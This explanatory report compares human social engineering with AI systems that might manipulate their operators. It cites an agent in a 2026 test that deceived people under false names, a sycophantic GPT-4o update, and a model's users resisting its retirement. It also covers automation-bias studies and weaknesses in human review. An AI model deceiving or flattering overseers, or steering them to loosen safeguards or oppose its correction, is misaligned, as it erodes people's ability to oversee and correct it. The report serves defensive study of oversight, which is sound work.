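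An AI attacker may not need that much skill, because it can make many attempts. According to Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack*, software security specialists say that tricking maintainers is an old method, and the new danger is that agents can do it on a scale no human team could match. Jia Tan's campaign took years of skilled work on a single project. In one exercise, AISI made 43 runs of Mythos 5. Anyone with a similar model and enough computing power could make thousands, against projects where no one like the student is reading the code.

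## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Social engineering is a fairly close precedent for the agent in the July 2026 test, which approached strangers under false names. Writers on AI risk worry more about an AI system influencing the operators it works for. Social engineering is a less close precedent for that, because most of the recorded attackers were outsiders who had to pretend to belong.

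### Human attackers and AI systems

| | Human social engineer | AI system working with its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Usually false, so a check can expose it | Genuine and already known |
| Motive | Usually clear, most often money | Uncertain, and perhaps none beyond the assigned task |
| Access to the target | The attacker has to win it, often with a pretext | Comes with the job |
| Time | Expensive, so long attacks are rare | Cheap, with contact every working day |
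| Number of attempts | Few, except in mass mailings | Potentially very many, across many copies |
| Knowledge of the target | Pieced together from outside | May include the target's files and messages |
| Defender's power to inspect and correct the attacker | Very little before an arrest | Developers can record, rerun, test and retrain the system |

A false identity is often the easiest part of an attack to expose. No "Mike Hansen" worked in the bank's international division, and one phone call would have revealed that. An AI system that asks its operators for wider access makes no false claim about who it is. Its reason for wanting the access or its account of how it will use that access may be false, but operators can't check either in a staff directory.

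An AI system may also know its operators far better than most attackers know their targets. The Indiana researchers had to use public web pages to find out who their targets' friends were, whereas an AI assistant may have read an operator's email and seen which arguments she accepted last month. This knowledge may help it less than people fear, since personal details added little to political persuasion. But phishing emails worked better when they used such details to fit the target's work, and requests from an AI colleague would nearly always fit.

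Running many copies of a model creates many chances for it to mislead someone and for the developer to notice. A developer that catches its model misleading one customer can withdraw every copy, whereas a fraudster caught at one bank can try another under a new name. However, the copies share the same faults, so asking one whether another is telling the truth may reveal little.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

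The biggest difference in the defender's favour is that developers can study an AI system and change it. Nobody could replay Rifkin's phone call with a more suspicious clerk to see what Rifkin would have done, but the researchers who investigated the July incident did something close to that with Mythos 5. They restarted it from its own notes with different information about its target. Developers can also retrain a model that behaves badly, an option a bank doesn't have with a thief.

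Newer models often detect when they are being tested, and developers can only train away behaviour they have noticed. Records help only if someone examines them and looks for the right thing. Jia Tan's messages were public for about two years before anyone recognised them as evidence of an attack. Inspection should work best against manipulation that a model attempts often, because there will be many examples to find.

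Another difference is that the human attackers all wanted something, while an AI system may have no aim of its own. A system that only does its task has no reason to manipulate its operators. But the goal its testers had assigned was enough to make the July agent start deceiving people.

Organisations can take precautions without first settling the question of motive. Banks ask for two signatures on large payments without assuming that their clerks are thieves, and the second signature also catches honest mistakes. The objection is stronger against burdensome precautions. If AI systems very rarely mislead their operators and a check slows down every task, the delays could outweigh the harm it prevents. Herley made the same complaint about security advice.

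A 10 per cent failure rate from a phishing trial also shouldn't be used to predict how often operators would switch off a safeguard. Someone who clicks a link about holiday policy doesn't realise she is giving anything away, whereas an operator who switches off a safeguard knows roughly what he is doing.

But few of the targets in the worst cases knowingly gave up a safeguard either. Lasse Collin thought he was sharing the work on XZ Utils, and a help desk worker who resets a login thinks they are helping a colleague. An AI system could make requests that look just as ordinary, such as asking for access to one more folder to finish a report. This answers the objection for small, routine requests. The closest evidence on open requests to remove an important safeguard is the AI-box game, which the gatekeepers seem to win most of the time.

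### The AI system as a trusted colleague

The comparison with phishing understates the problem in one respect. Phishing usually comes from strangers, and staff can learn to be wary of them. Operators can't be as wary of every message from an AI system they use to save effort. Attacks by trusted insiders and long-running attacks are closer precedents, as in the cases of Jia Tan and the man NASA staff took for a fellow engineer.

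Jia Tan's good work was probably a cover, while an AI system does good work because people built it to. Its record is evidence of how well it will do the next ordinary task, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a rare request where its aims might differ from its operators'. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions the assumption that companies will oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees, partly because people come to trust AI more and scrutinize it less over time.

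Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how a good record affects trust. In their first experiment, 123 students answered hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about.

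A model that had been right four times persuaded students to accept a false answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a model that had been right only twice. The groups had just 24 and 21 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The students were also so unsure of their answers that the researchers expected about 40 per cent to switch by chance. Four conversations are a much shorter record than two years of patches, but the result supports the worry that an adviser can earn trust with good advice and then misuse it.

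Even a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 per cent of students in the fifth conversation. People did learn to discount bad advisers when they got feedback. Across the experiments, they followed consistently helpful models 67 per cent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback they didn't learn this, and the unhelpful models persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the helpful ones. An operator who approves a change to a system may get no feedback for months, and may then be unable to tell whether the AI's advice caused a problem.

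In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83 against 65 per cent), and that a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones. The students in the first experiment could tell roughly how often their adviser had been wrong, but not why. Those whose model was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate misleading almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. An operator who catches a bad recommendation also has to work out why it was wrong. AI systems make many honest mistakes, so it will usually be one of those, and a deliberate attempt to mislead could easily be mistaken for another.

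### Automation bias

People also accept bad advice from machines that nobody has set up to persuade them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its wrong advice or by missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Researchers first described it in aviation.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

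| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. The second figure overstates its influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure and is still substantial. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

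Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the decision to give no answer, which is more relevant to a reviewer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people working alone declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 3 per cent of the time. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

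Film trivia is an odd subject, and the researchers picked questions the AI would fail. But "I don't know" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can say, because the question then goes to someone who can check. If a fluent answer stops reviewers from noticing that they don't know, they will have less reason to use other checks.

Expertise only partly protects people from misleading suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. A real product with that error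 rate would probably lose its users' trust quickly.

Other research suggests that automation bias is weaker at work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. In the seven that gave experts a realistic version of their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a program could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors didn't copy its output. The trial didn't test how they would handle a report designed to mislead them.

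People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Such distrust gives some protection against a misleading AI, but it also leads people to reject good advice.

Automation bias therefore varies too much for any single rate to describe operators. Like the experts in these studies, operators have a stake in the work, but they may also be supervising tasks outside their expertise, at a speed that makes careful reading impossible. The effort required also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

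Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it, because operators who keep getting approval requests stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do a task lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in 1983. The argument about fatigue is convincing and matches what employees told Lain and colleagues about clicking through their email. The evidence that AI erodes skills is still early, and some of it is self-reported.

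### Influence without a plan to deceive

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released, was sentient. His job had included testing whether it produced hateful language. He brought in a lawyer to represent it and published an edited conversation in which LaMDA said it was afraid of being turned off. Google replied that the evidence didn't support him, put him on leave and dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

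Nobody has shown that LaMDA was trying to recruit an ally. It had learned from human writing how to continue a conversation, and one of Lemoine's questions assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. Yet Lemoine, who was assigned to test the system, ended up acting on its behalf, which is an outcome many social engineers would want. His colleagues were not persuaded, so the case is good evidence that this can happen to a knowledgeable person but no evidence that it happens often.

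Attachment affected far more people when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so these percentages are a poor guide to everybody else. The movement was much larger than this sample, though, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 of its posts by theme.

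*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The protest supports that warning to a degree, since withdrawing a model is one of the main ways to correct it and OpenAI found this harder than expected. But much of the anger arose because customers had lost a product they paid for and weren't given a choice. OpenAI did stop offering GPT-4o through its developer interface in February 2026, so the attachment delayed the company more than it constrained it.

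Flattery is the clearest example of how a model can come to influence people without planning to. During training, a developer rates a model's answers by several measures and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those measures. Users sometimes prefer agreement, so their ratings probably pushed the model towards it. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

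OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the users who tried the model early had liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and trusted the positive results. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because they liked the flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers about a conflict felt more in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers about 9 per cent higher in quality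 and trusted the model more.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their first leanings even though the model flattered them, and they did not prefer a more flattering version. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering answers with unflattering ones, while Schwardmann looked at the overall effect of advice that also contained useful information. When he made the model more flattering, its advice moved people less. Both studies therefore suggest that flattery strengthens what people already think, but their results differ on whether people want it.

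Neither study tested people who supervise AI systems. If an operator already suspects that a safeguard is a nuisance, a flattering assistant might well agree, even if its only goal is to please the operator.

A search for lies would miss most of this influence, because "your plan is sensible" is an opinion and nobody can check whether LaMDA was afraid. A search for deceptive intentions in a model's written reasoning would also find nothing if the model had none. Each flattering reply may be harmless alone, and the effect may appear only over hundreds of conversations. Researchers can detect such influence by comparing the decisions of people who used a system with those of people who didn't, as the experiments on flattery did.

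### Which defences carry over?

Security professionals developed their defences against outsiders, so some of those defences address the wrong threat when the request comes from an AI system that is authorised to work inside the organisation.

| Defence | What still works | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Second-channel check | Checking the AI's claims against people or records it doesn't control | Confirming its identity, which nobody doubts |
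| Phishing-resistant login | Keeping outsiders from posing as operators | Protecting an operator from a misleading request after login |
| Second approver | Another judgement, based on separate information | Independence, if both approvers read the same AI's summary |
| Limits on access, and waiting periods | Limiting the harm however persuasive the request was | Protection if one person can lift the limit on request |
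| Training in warning signs | A general reminder that AI advice can be wrong | Spotting odd senders or clumsy wording |
| Reporting without blame | Early warning, which may apply to every copy of a model | Catching influence that nobody noticed |

A second-channel check needs the largest change. Against a fraudster, a phone call can establish whether the finance chief really sent the request. With an AI system, the operator has to check whether its claims are true, for example by reading the original test results instead of its summary. This takes longer than a phone call and requires someone who understands the results. The check also fails if the AI wrote the records or chose which ones to show.

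A second approver is useful for the same reason as in a bank and has the same weakness. Two people who rely on one AI's summary are likely to make the same mistake. Having each approver decide before seeing the AI's advice can help, since research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows that people then rely less on it. Asking the AI to explain itself is less dependable, because explanations can increase overreliance, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

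Limits that don't depend on one person's judgement are the defence against social engineering that applies best to AI manipulation. An AI system that can't reach the payment network can't make a payment, however much its operator trusts it. But people use AI agents because the agents can do a lot without asking, so each limit makes an agent less useful, and somebody will regularly have good reasons to relax it. The decision to relax a limit is then the one most worth protecting, and it should involve people who don't work with the system every day.

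*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that organisations should test human review of an AI's work as they would any other security measure, instead of assuming, as they often do, that the reviewer will catch what matters. According to the paper, review is stronger when the reviewer has independent evidence, knows where the information came from, and has the time and authority to disagree. It is weaker when the AI's output is the main basis for the decision. The paper considers outside attackers who plant misleading text for an AI to read. Its argument applies equally well to an AI that misleads people for its own reasons, because the reviewer sees the same distorted summary either way.

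*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgement. Part of the problem is how much the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only the overall plan can't catch an error in the details, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. It recommends measuring how often reviewers detect problems, how well they respond, and how much time and mental effort the review takes.

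Organisations could test the people who review an AI system's work much as they test employees with simulated phishing, by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result would depend heavily on how obvious the errors were, just as failure rates in simulated phishing depend on the lure. Frequent test errors would also make reviewers more alert than usual. A good score would therefore be an optimistic estimate of how many errors the same people would catch in normal work, after a long period in which the system had made none.
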